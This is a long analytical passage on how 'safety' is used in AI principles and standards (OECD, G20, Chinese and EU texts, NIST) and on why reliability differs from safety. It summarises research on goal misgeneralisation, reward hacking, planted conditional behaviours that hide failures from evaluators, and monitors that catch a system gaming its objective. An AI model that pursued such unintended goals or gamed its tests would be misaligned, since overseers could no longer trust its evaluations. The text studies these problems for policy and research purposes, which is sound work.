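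The 2019 clause has no provision for stopping a system. The OECD added one in 2024, covering how systems can be overridden, repaired and decommissioned. The nearest equivalent in 2019 was a "capacity for human determination", which was part of a different principle, on human-centred values. The five principles do not mention general intelligence or loss of control.

The G20 adopted the OECD's safety clause almost at once. Its trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and included the clause unchanged in a set of AI principles attached to their statement. The G20 leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka at the end of the month. The principles were non-binding, and the clause was general enough to be easy to accept. Still, China and Russia, which were not OECD members, had now endorsed the same sentence on robust, secure and safe AI as the United States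 and the European Union.

### "Anquan" and "Sicherheit"

China had two sets of AI principles by then. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, issued the Beijing AI Principles with leading universities and an industry group on 25 May 2019. On 17 June, an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight governance principles for "responsible AI".

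Both lists go further than the OECD on advanced AI. The Beijing principles, under "long-term planning", encourage continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The national committee, under "agile governance", wanted researchers to keep studying and anticipating the risks of more advanced AI. Like the Asilomar principles, both lists put this outside their main clause on safety. The drafters in Beijing don't seem to have found the subject too controversial to include, though a call for research commits a government to very little.

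The safety clauses are harder to compare with the others because Mandarin has one everyday word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The German word *Sicherheit* also covers both, and the most obvious German translation of the OECD's "robust, secure and safe" would use *sicher* for both "secure" and "safe".

The Beijing principle on controlling risks aims to improve the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of AI systems. In Chinese, the goal is three kinds of *anquan*: of data, of the system itself and of the external environment. The official English version translates the word as "security" for the data, "safety and security" for the system and "safety" for the environment. These choices are reasonable, since data can be stolen and robots can harm their surroundings. For the system itself, the translator evidently couldn't choose between the two words and used both.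 How often the English version mentions safety therefore depends partly on the translator's decisions.

The ambiguity in the national principles affects what an assessor would have to do. The fifth principle is headed *anquan kekong*, which can mean "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". It ends by calling for more capacity to assess and control AI *anquan*. If this means safety, the assessor should look for cases like the asthma patients, where a system does harm without being attacked. If it means security, the assessor should try corrupting the training data to see what happens. These jobs need different people, and an agency with a small budget might pay for only one of them. The sentence calling for this capacity also mentions robustness and resistance to interference, which suggests security, but the sentence before it is about reliability, transparency and controllability,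 which suggests safety. The committee may well have meant both, since *anquan* covers both meanings.

Specialists can distinguish safety from security even in languages that use one word for both. German engineers say *funktionale Sicherheit* for functional safety and *Informationssicherheit* for information security, and Chinese has similar compounds. Many Germans use the English words. A technical standard with detailed definitions can therefore distinguish the two in any language. This is harder in a list of principles, where the word often stands alone in a heading, with a sentence or two to explain it.

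Japan's 2017 draft avoided the ambiguity by calling the safety principle *anzen* and the security principle *sekyuriti*, a loanword from English. But *anzen* is written with the same two characters as *anquan*, so a Chinese reader could easily take the Japanese safety principle to be about hackers as well.

From about 2014, Chinese rules on technology for banks and other sensitive users also called for products that were *anquan kekong*, usually translated as "secure and controllable". Foreign companies took this as a preference for domestic suppliers. An AI system with a Chinese manufacturer and source code open to inspection could be controllable in that sense even if its operators were unable to stop it.

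## Was "safety" redefined?

In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 AI principles documents. They found a principle on safety or security in 81% of them, or 29 documents, although they also give the figure as "about three-quarters", which would be 27. They coded 61% for safety (22 documents), 67% for security (24) and 11% for predictability (4). If only 29 documents covered the theme, at least 17 must have mentioned both safety and security, since 22 + 24 − 29 = 17.

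Fjeld and colleagues defined safety as a system's proper internal functioning and the avoidance of unintended harm, while security concerned external threats. Engineers would distinguish the two terms in roughly the same way. But this definition of safety treats reliability ("proper functioning") and freedom from harm as if one came with the other, and it sets no tolerable level of risk.

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 documents and grouped safety with security, protection, precaution, prevention and a few other terms under "non-maleficence", a term from medical ethics for the duty to do no harm. Sixty of the documents (71%) had something in this category, but some of them may not have mentioned safety, because a document that asked only for "precaution" could be included. Harm in these documents mainly meant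 discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury, and only bodily injury is clearly harm under ISO/IEC Guide 51. The figure is therefore good evidence that drafters wanted to prevent harm, but weaker evidence that they thought about safety as safety engineers do.

### What a count can't show

Both teams chose their own categories, and the choice affects the result. In an early account of the Harvard project, the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2019) reported eight key themes, including "safety and security" and "human control of technology". If a document required that people be able to switch a system off, a coder could file that under human control, and the safety figures wouldn't include it. Loss of control may therefore look rarer in discussions of safety than it was.

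Others sorted the same kind of material differently. Ceweb.br's *Mapping principles of artificial intelligence*, a Brazilian comparison, used six categories of its own and paired safety with reliability, and security with privacy, much as Microsoft had. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) puts "security and safety" under doing no harm, and "technical robustness and safety" under competence, which it explains as "function well".

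The Harvard definition doesn't exclude catastrophe either, because human extinction as a side effect, which Yampolskiy and Fox feared, would be unintended harm. The 84 documents reviewed by Jobin and her Zurich co-authors included the Asilomar principles, which name "catastrophic or existential risks". But when they summarised the harms in those documents, they mentioned loss of trust, loss of skills and "radical individualism", not extinction. They were summarising what was common, so someone who read only the summary would not learn about the Asilomar clause.

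Readers also can't tell from a shared text what each drafter meant by it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI issued its 2018 draft "without prejudice to the individual position of its members on specific points". Jobin and her co-authors reported that, across their whole collection, organisations that agreed on a principle often disagreed about how to interpret it, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to carry it out.

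The counts support the claim that most of these documents addressed safety or security, and that most of the safety clauses used the word in its usual engineering sense. Saying that "safety" was redefined is a stronger claim, because it means that people replaced an earlier meaning with a new one.

### Three meanings of "AI safety"

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), distinguishes three definitions of the field. Under the *Safety Conception*, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harms from the development and use of AI, including bias, invasion of privacy and human extinction. Under the *Catastrophic Conception*, the field is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems. Under the *Engineering Conception*, a project belongs if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards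 and analysing how likely they are.

Despite the similar names, the Engineering Conception concerns how people work, while the engineering sense of "safety" concerns the result. On which harms matter, Guide 51 is closer to the Safety Conception because it covers both bruises and disasters, though it is somewhat narrower because it doesn't mention discrimination or privacy.

The principles redefined "AI safety" if the phrase meant the Catastrophic Conception in 2015 and they then used it for product failures alone. If the drafters simply took the word "safety" from engineering and applied it to AI, they changed very little. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example of something like the Safety Conception. That description fits only loosely, because the paper treated privacy and fairness as separate subjects.

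Harding and Kirk-Giannini are more interested in which meaning of "safety" would be best than in which came first. They think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but often treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal to AI safety. So they test a definition by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether it helps reduce harm.

On the first test, they point out that most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. A method for working out what happens inside a model has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it was trained on, so the Catastrophic Conception would separate two problems with the same cause. The Engineering Conception also leaves out too much. It excludes a proposal to license the largest models and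 the philosophical argument that capable machines would have reason to seek power, because neither uses engineering methods.

For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The other two start by giving some projects lower priority because the harm is too small or too near, or because the method isn't engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect these two communities to prevent less harm. They add that under the Catastrophic Conception, if two papers reported much the same experiments, only the one that linked them to future systems would count as safety research. A company could also talk about distant dangers while resisting rules on what it sells today.

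One objection is that catastrophe would get less attention in such a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would get less only if it deserved less. Work on catastrophe would no longer come first automatically, but it would still come first if it prevented the most harm (they suspect that it wouldn't). This is true of their imagined community because they stipulate that it ranks projects by merit. Real funders have to estimate merit, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A team that halves the number of slurs a chatbot produces can show a funder the figures, while one that may have made loss of control slightly less likely in twenty years has nothing comparable to show and might lose the grant even if its work was worth more. A broad field could reserve some money for work that is hard to assess, so the objection doesn't refute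 the Safety Conception, but the definition alone won't solve the problem.

### Four explanations

Between 2016 and 2019, most drafters wrote about systems that work properly and don't cause accidents. There are at least four possible reasons, and more than one may apply to the same document.

The most mundane explanation is that *the drafters kept the ordinary engineering sense* of "safety". Japan's experts recommended intrinsic and functional safety by name, the US government wanted AI developers to learn from people who build aircraft and power plants, and the OECD wrote about foreseeable misuse and unreasonable risk. When drafters addressed loss of control, they often gave it a separate heading, such as "controllability" in Japan or "human control" at Asilomar. One would expect this from people who thought "safety" already had a settled meaning.

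They didn't keep that meaning very carefully, though. Several clauses are mostly about reliability, and few address tolerable risk. The US research plan of 2016 is an exception, because it included self-modifying AI in its strategy on safety and security. The strongest evidence against this explanation would be an early draft of a safety clause that covered loss of control, with those words later deleted. The European draft of 2018 comes closest, but its passage on self-improving machines was on a separate page of "critical concerns" and was never part of the safety requirement.

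That page is the best evidence for a second explanation, that *the drafters doubted superintelligence*. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the expert group if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. Their colleague Thomas Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely, but thought it wrong to ignore them. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) wrote on his blog that text he and Metzinger had prepared towards the end of the group's work did not appear in the final version.

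*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that months of discussion would bring the two sides closer. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Participants in this survey read material about AI safety, and their views on the risk changed only modestly, if at all. An alarming essay and a mainstream press article had much the same effect.

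Other pressures besides doubts about superintelligence shaped the page of concerns. The law firm Freshfields noted in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* that an earlier, leaked draft had listed "red lines", AI applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The published draft had "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger blamed industry, which he accused of prolonging ethical debates to delay legislation. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guidelines a compromise he isn't proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. Neither of the people said to have threatened to leave represented a company, though AlgorithmWatch adds that Floridi had recently wanted to join Google's ethics board.

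Doubt about superintelligence explains why some documents have no long-term clauses, or only a footnote, but it explains much less about the wording of safety clauses. Many participants at Asilomar took superintelligence seriously enough to approve five clauses about the long term, yet their safety principle requires systems to be "safe and secure", much as the OECD's does.

Not everyone who left superintelligence out thought it impossible. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, which sets out AlgorithmWatch's position, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object when superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need governing. A drafter could have held that view in 2019 and written only about existing products.

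A third explanation is that *people who worried about catastrophe chose words that others would accept*. The 2015 open letter, with its "robust and beneficial" AI, fits this well, and so does Amodei's remark that his difference with people who worried about the long term was "tactical". Avin and Belfield's *CSER advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI* is a smaller example. It describes their employer, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as a group that "studies the security implications of emerging technologies". That is a mild description of research on the end of humanity, but it comes just after the centre's name, so they can hardly have been hiding anything.

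Better evidence comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which reported that no known technical research agenda explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. By then people who worried about that risk had been writing technical agendas for at least five years, so some of them had presumably chosen to say little about it. They may have been tactful or thought the risk irrelevant to the mathematics. ARCHES also suggests a more innocent reason, calling it "a feature, not a bug" that many ideas relevant to existential safety have present-day counterparts in ordinary safety and ethics. A researcher could work on side effects because of both existential risk and present-day problems, but mention only the reason that a reviewer would prefer.

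Many people also did not soften their words. MIRI wrote to the White House about superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute put existential risk into its principles, and Metzinger and Haggstrom asked for their passage to be included but were unsuccessful. For this explanation to cover the companies and governments too, people worried about catastrophe would have to have written or at least influenced their safety clauses. Letters or drafts could show that, but the published wording can't, because someone who tactfully left out their worries about catastrophe could have written the same sentence as someone who had never heard of Bostrom.

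The last explanation is that *drafters preferred what they could test*. The 2025 survey of experts quotes Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and later described two approaches to the subject. The "engineering" approach starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to get worse. The "philosophy" approach starts from very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that would be implausible with current ones. Olah had described the five problems in 2016 almost exactly as Steinhardt describes the engineering approach, so testability probably explains why the researchers chose them.

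The idea that drafters cared mainly about testing explains the principle documents less well. Nobody could test a system against the Partnership on AI's undefined "secure constraints" or Google's repeated "appropriate". Interruptibility, or whether a system stops when someone presses the stop button, can be tested. Yet the US government left it out of its pages on safety and control, though Bostrom's institute had told it that research on the topic was ready to begin. If testing had been the main concern, the documents would probably have more clauses about interruptibility.

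The first explanation needs the fewest assumptions and fits the most documents, if "engineering sense" is read loosely. Doubt about superintelligence clearly mattered in Brussels. Tact and testability explain the choices of researchers in 2015 and 2016 better than those of the officials and companies who came later, though officials who adopted the researchers' five problems also adopted the effects of those choices. None of the four explanations requires that anyone intended to change what "safety" meant.

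### Who changed the word first?

One could also argue that writers on advanced AI were the ones who redefined "safety", and that the drafters of the principles restored its older meaning. Engineers had defined the word long before Yampolskiy and Fox borrowed the name "safety engineering".

This is partly right. Yampolskiy and Fox changed the standard that a safe system has to meet by rejecting the idea of a tolerable failure rate. But they still used "safe" to mean that people would not come to harm, even though they had a much larger hazard in mind. Nuclear engineers also applied the word "safety" to a hazard far larger than a rotating blade, and nobody accuses them of redefining it. Unlike Yampolskiy and Fox, however, they kept using the earlier methods, and still estimate how often a reactor core will melt.

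The order is different for the phrase "AI safety" than for the word "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that the Catastrophic Conception has been around as long as the phrase. Their support for this is thin. A footnote quotes MIRI on why early research matters, but the quoted passage mentions "aligning future AI systems", not safety. The announcement of the 2015 open letter is better evidence, since the only "AI safety researchers" it named worked on superintelligence. AI researchers had worried about ordinary harm before then. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous software unless researchers could make it safe, though there was no field called "AI safety" at the time. Both later objected to the attention given to superintelligence.

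From 2016, many more people began to use the phrase "AI safety", which had mostly belonged to a small group, and they used it for ordinary accidents. "Widened" describes this better than "redefined", because the older users didn't have to give the phrase up. MIRI recommended "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to the White House. But the older users did start to need extra words, apparently because the plain phrase had become ambiguous, just as people began to say "acoustic guitar" only after electric guitars appeared. The US research plan of October 2016 uses "long-term AI safety" for machines that rewrite themselves, and ARCHES used "existential safety" in 2020. The same year Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote about "AGI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini take this to be another name for AI safety. They also cite a 2022 guide by the AI researcher Sam Bowman, who used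 the two terms interchangeably while admitting that "AI safety" was vague enough to mean other things.

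## Is a robust and reliable AI system a safe one?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two hospitals use AI systems to decide which pneumonia patients to admit, and each system makes 1,000,000 decisions. System A violates its specification once in 10,000 decisions, and each violation harms one patient, so A harms 100 patients. System B never violates its specification, which requires it to send home anyone whose records predict a low risk of death. Like the system in Microsoft's 2018 book, B wrongly rates asthma patients as low-risk, which harms one patient in every 1,000 decisions, or 1,000 patients in total. B is perfectly reliable but harms ten times as many patients as A.

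The general relation is:

P(harm) = P(harm and specification violated) + P(harm and specification met)

Every harmful decision either violates the specification or meets it. Reliability limits only the harm from violations. A system with reliability *R* violates its specification with probability 1 − *R*, so harmful violations can't be more common than that. For A, 1 − *R* is 0.0001, so at most 100 of its million decisions can do this kind of harm. Harm from decisions that meet the specification is *permitted harm*. Reliability sets no limit on permitted harm, and all of B's harm is permitted.

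Making a system more reliable can increase the harm it does. If B broke down on a random half of its decisions, and a doctor took over those cases and got them right, B would harm 500 people instead of 1,000. Repairing the fault would raise the number back to 1,000. Robustness can also increase harm, because a robust B would keep sending asthma patients home even when the records were messy or the network was slow.

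A system can also be unreliable but safe. System C stops on one decision in 100 and hands the patient to a doctor, and otherwise it meets a specification that permits no harm.

| System | Violations | Reliability | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 99.99% | 100 |
| B | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| C | 10,000 | 99% | 0 |

Engineers build many machines to fail the way C does. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, calls this "safe fail" and gives electrical fuses, dead man's switches on trains and safety valves on boilers as examples. The equivalent in machine learning is the reject option, where a model reports that it can't give a reliable prediction and a person decides instead. A model usually rejects cases close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney points out that a rare kind of patient may be far from that boundary only because the training data included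 nobody similar, and he would send such patients to a person every time. C is safe only because a doctor is available, and an autopilot can't simply stop in mid-flight.

### Leveson and Varshney

Nancy Leveson, the pioneer of system safety on whom Dobbe draws, has long argued that safety and reliability are different properties and that a system can have either without the other. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its legs produced false signals as they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they would. Neither the legs nor the software had broken, but the software, following its requirements, most probably mistook the signals for a landing and shut down the engines too early.

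On this view, a single part can be reliable but can't be safe by itself. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) likewise call safety an "emergent property" of a system of people and machines. They advise against looking for one root cause, because feedback, competitive pressure and tired operators who ignore alarms may all contribute. B's harm also comes from an accurate prediction combined with the hospital's use of it to decide who got treatment.

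Varshney, who worked at IBM, published his account five months before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He defines safety as the minimisation of risk and *epistemic uncertainty* about harmful events. An unwanted event counts as harmful only if its severity passes some threshold, so a badly compressed video isn't a safety matter. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when people don't know the probabilities but could in principle find them out. This definition doesn't include *specification*, so B's 1,000 patients count in full. *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a follow-up from October 2016, keeps the same definition.

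Varshney's criticism of ordinary machine learning follows from this. Training usually minimises the average error over *m* examples,

(1/*m*) Σ *L*(*h*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *h*(*xᵢ*) is the model's prediction for example *i*, *yᵢ* is the right answer and *L* measures the gap between them. This deals with risk but not with uncertainty. The examples may come from a different population than the patients. They may include nobody of a certain kind, and then the prediction depends on assumptions built into the model. A good average also means little to a clinic that will use the model on a handful of people. And *L* measures how far off a prediction was, which isn't the same as what the mistake cost someone.

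Varshney recommends, among other remedies, using models that people can read and leaving out features that don't cause the outcome. A doctor reading B's model could have seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and objected. He concedes that such models may be less accurate on data like the training data. He defines safety as minimising risk but, unlike ISO and IEC, doesn't specify when the remaining risk is tolerable.

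The EU's and the OECD's 2019 definitions distinguish B from a safe system because each includes a condition about harm as well as one about working properly. A clause that requires only performance as designed doesn't make this distinction.

Some recent work still treats the properties together. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, survey AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through software tools. They make "Safety and Robustness" one of their two main topics and discuss value alignment only as context. At Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, count safety as one of four dimensions *of* reliability. Their safety score is

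1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation),

where an AI judge compares each task with a list of constraints, such as charging the right amount or checking a customer's identity, and grades the severity of violations from 0.25 to 1. If the constraints come from the specification and all of A's violations are severe, A scores 0.9999 and B scores a perfect 1. The score leaves out permitted harm altogether.

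Rabanser and colleagues say they use "safety" narrowly, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, overall reliability improved only slightly, although the newest models violated constraints much less often.

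Severity matters for A and B too, because the equation counts all harms equally. If A's 100 patients died and B's 1,000 patients each lost an afternoon, B would be the safer system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which adopts the Princeton dimensions, notes that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic.

### "Then write a better specification"

B has a bad specification, and a good one would rule out harm. If a specification forbids every harmful act, permitted harm is zero and P(harm) can't exceed 1 − *R*. Reliability then makes a system safe, up to a known failure rate. Engineers depend on this when the hazards are few and familiar, as with the rotating blade.

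But then the difficulty lies in writing the specification. "Harm nobody" is easy to write, but testing a system against it requires knowing which decisions do harm. Whoever wrote B's specification would have needed to know that asthma patients survived because of their treatment, and if they had known that, they wouldn't have made the mistake.

People may also disagree about what counts as harm. Varshney's example is a system that approves loans. Applicants want approval whether or not they are likely to repay, the lender wants to approve only people who will probably repay, and society wants the system not to discriminate by race or sex. The usual training objective represents only the lender's interest, so a system can meet it perfectly and still treat a group of applicants unfairly. Writing the objective more carefully won't help until somebody decides whose interests count.

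In machine learning, even a correct specification may not be enough. The blade's builders put "5 mm" and "one second" directly into the machine, but a learning system gets examples and rewards, and several different rules may fit all of them.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

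They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. It differs from reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task, as when a robot covers up a mess. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct throughout, and the agent scored badly on it once the coin was moved.

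The agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. A third agent earned points for opening chests with keys, in training mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

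In terms of the equation, a runner that misses the coin has violated its specification, so this isn't permitted harm. By the strict definition it isn't robust either, but someone who tests robustness by checking whether the agent still avoids obstacles and finishes the level would rate it fully robust. Langosco and colleagues originally called the problem "objective robustness failure", a name that places the failure in the agent's objective rather than its skill. They consider this more dangerous than plain incompetence, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can bring about much worse states than one that gets stuck.

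The remedy was simple in this case. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more often. The original levels had also varied, but not in the position of the coin. The designers could fix the problem because they had created it deliberately and knew which feature to vary.

A similar effect occurs in some language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 school maths problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. They rewarded only correct answers. When they then shuffled the options in 135 new questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, fell from 82% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time.

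Some models could still do the arithmetic but chose option A even after working out the right number. In Qwen2.5-3B, an AI judge found this on about 66% of the test questions, but a simpler check that looked for the right number in the reasoning found it on only 19%, so the exact rate is uncertain. Another small model, offered a choice between a harmful act and honest work, chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. That result comes from a single prompt, and it shows a habit of choosing A more than bad values.

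The experiment shows that a language model can learn the wrong rule from correct rewards, and that a test lopsided in the same way as the training data wouldn't reveal it. But these models were small, their training data was deliberately lopsided, and the larger Qwen2.5 models kept their accuracy under the same training, so the experiment doesn't show that the most capable systems of 2026 do this.

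*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how work that usually helps a system cope with new conditions may be useless or harmful. Suppose a system plans ahead using a model of how the world works, and judges the results by a biased idea of what is good. Improving its model of the world makes its plans more competent, but they still aim at the wrong goal.

### Safety and existential safety

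In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (a later co-author of the coin paper) raise a related worry about safety research itself. They distinguish safety from *existential safety*, which concerns humanity's survival, and connect the two in three steps.

They say that the AI systems in use in 2020 posed no existential risk because their abilities and uses were too limited. But those systems did raise ordinary safety problems, such as self-driving cars that could kill people, and some of the solutions might carry over to much more capable systems. Problems that people don't usually call safety problems, such as fairness and accountability, could also threaten human survival if AI gained enough influence over the world, just as a badly governed institution can endanger the public.

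The warning applies to the middle step. A technique that works on present systems but fails to generalise to more powerful ones could give "a false sense of security". Critch and Krueger treat the question of which techniques will generalise as a research subject in its own right. Engineers could make a mistake like the CoinRun agent's. If they have tested a safety method only on weak systems, where it always worked, they can't tell whether it works because it makes systems safe or because weak systems are easy to control.

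Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built an artificial case of such false assurance. They gave a small language model two alternative behaviours. As "Alice" it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, which a developer who saw only the A results would have reported as an improvement, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

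In another version the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on 2025 tasks but left it underperforming on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't help with 2027. A company that retrained and tested such a model every year would see good results on the past year's tasks while the model continued to underperform on new ones. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these behaviours and say that natural failures may look quite different, so the experiment shows only that the pattern is possible. It doesn't show how likely the pattern is outside the laboratory, and the broader question that Critch and Krueger raised also remains open.

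### Counting nines

None of this means that reliability is irrelevant to catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that it matters more there than elsewhere, and they measure it in "nines". An event with success probability *p* has

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

nines of reliability. A probability of 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times rarer.

For most products, the remaining risk eventually becomes acceptable, and another "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, isn't worth the money. Hendrycks and Mazeika, like Yampolskiy and Fox, say that existential risk never becomes acceptable in this way. But Hendrycks and Mazeika don't ask for proof of safety, because they think total reliability is impossible and each additional nine is still worth having. If existential catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, adding a nine by cutting the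 annual chance from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 lengthens humanity's expected future from about 1,000 years to about 10,000.

They call this model simplistic, and it does assume that AI is the only danger. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance per year of extinction from something else, humanity has about 500 years on average. One more nine for AI raises this to about 909 years, and another raises it to about 990. The extra nines are still worth having, but they do bring diminishing returns.

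More importantly, the number of nines depends on what counts as success. A has four nines whether success means that a decision harms nobody or that it meets the specification, but B has three under the first definition and infinitely many under the second. The argument about humanity's lifetime works only with the first definition, because *p* has to be the probability that no catastrophe happens. A laboratory can't add nines of that kind just by making a system follow its instructions more exactly.

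Hendrycks and Mazeika don't assume that robustness alone makes an AI system safe. They divide AI safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and connect these with a rough formula in which risk depends on the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable to attacks and unusual events, while alignment reduces hazards in the system itself, such as a harmful goal or a tendency to seek power. They add that people might be unable to cope with the result if they lost control of a very capable system.

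Robustness research can still help when a system has the wrong goal, if researchers apply it to the safeguards. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour in a system. It can trigger a fail-safe, and it may catch a system that is gaming its objective. The detector itself needs to be robust, because it has to work in strange conditions and against a system whose behaviour might fool it. Making the detector more robust doesn't make the agent better at pursuing a wrong goal.

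*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about how capable systems fail. It splits a model's errors into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, the tendency to make different ones. The researchers asked three 2025 reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, the same questions at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

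If Hägele and colleagues are right, ordinary reliability work will prevent much of the harm. A system that makes a different mistake each time often gives the right answer on another try, and combining several answers made the errors less random in their experiments. But variance was only part of the error, and larger models made fewer errors overall. The main measurements also needed a known right answer, such as a correct option or a passed software test. B would have made no errors when judged by its specification, but its errors would have been pure bias when judged by what happened to the patients, since asking it 30 times would have sent the same patients home each time. Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

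## How did the wording pass into standards and law?

Some of the 2019 principles did not separate reliability from safety, but this did little practical harm because the principles were not binding. The wording matters more in a standard or a law, because somebody has to check a product against it and a company may have to pay if the product fails. Later drafters mostly kept the 2019 vocabulary but disagreed about which words belonged in the same clause. The European Union now has two separate sets of duties under the word "safety".

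### Pulling the words apart

In 2021 Georgetown's CSET began publishing *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs for policymakers. The series notes that engineers can validate an aircraft's control system and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure, but that nobody can yet do this for machine learning. It sorts the problems into robustness, assurance and specification, the headings DeepMind used in 2018. Robustness here means that a system stays "within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings", so a robot that reliably breaks vases is not robust. The brief on specification contrasts an easily specified task, picking out the tiles of a picture that contain a traffic light, with the many tasks whose purpose is hard to express mathematically. The series doesn't cover how organisations train the people who operate a system, and Dobbe later criticised the whole field partly for this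 omission.

None of the official texts that followed has a heading for specification. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 on behalf of 193 member states. Its principle on safety and security covers "unwanted harms (safety risks)" and "vulnerabilities to attack (security risks)". Fjeld and her Harvard colleagues had made almost the same distinction a year earlier, but the similar wording is the only evidence of a connection. Under UNESCO's principle, safety doesn't depend on whether a system works as designed, so the principle clearly covers the pneumonia system that sends asthma patients home. UNESCO also called for these risks to be "eliminated", which no safety engineer would promise.

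The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separated the words most carefully. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 lists "valid and reliable", "safe" and "secure and resilient" as three of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST defines "reliable" much as engineers do. A safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. By these definitions, the pneumonia system is reliable but not safe, and it isn't valid either if its intended use is to identify which patients need a hospital bed.

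NIST took its definitions of "reliable" and "safe" from a 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary, so the engineering sense of these words reached its framework through standards bodies as well as through the principles. NIST also adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation, and it published a table relating its seven characteristics to the OECD's principles. The table shows that NIST compared the two texts, but not that it copied from the OECD's.

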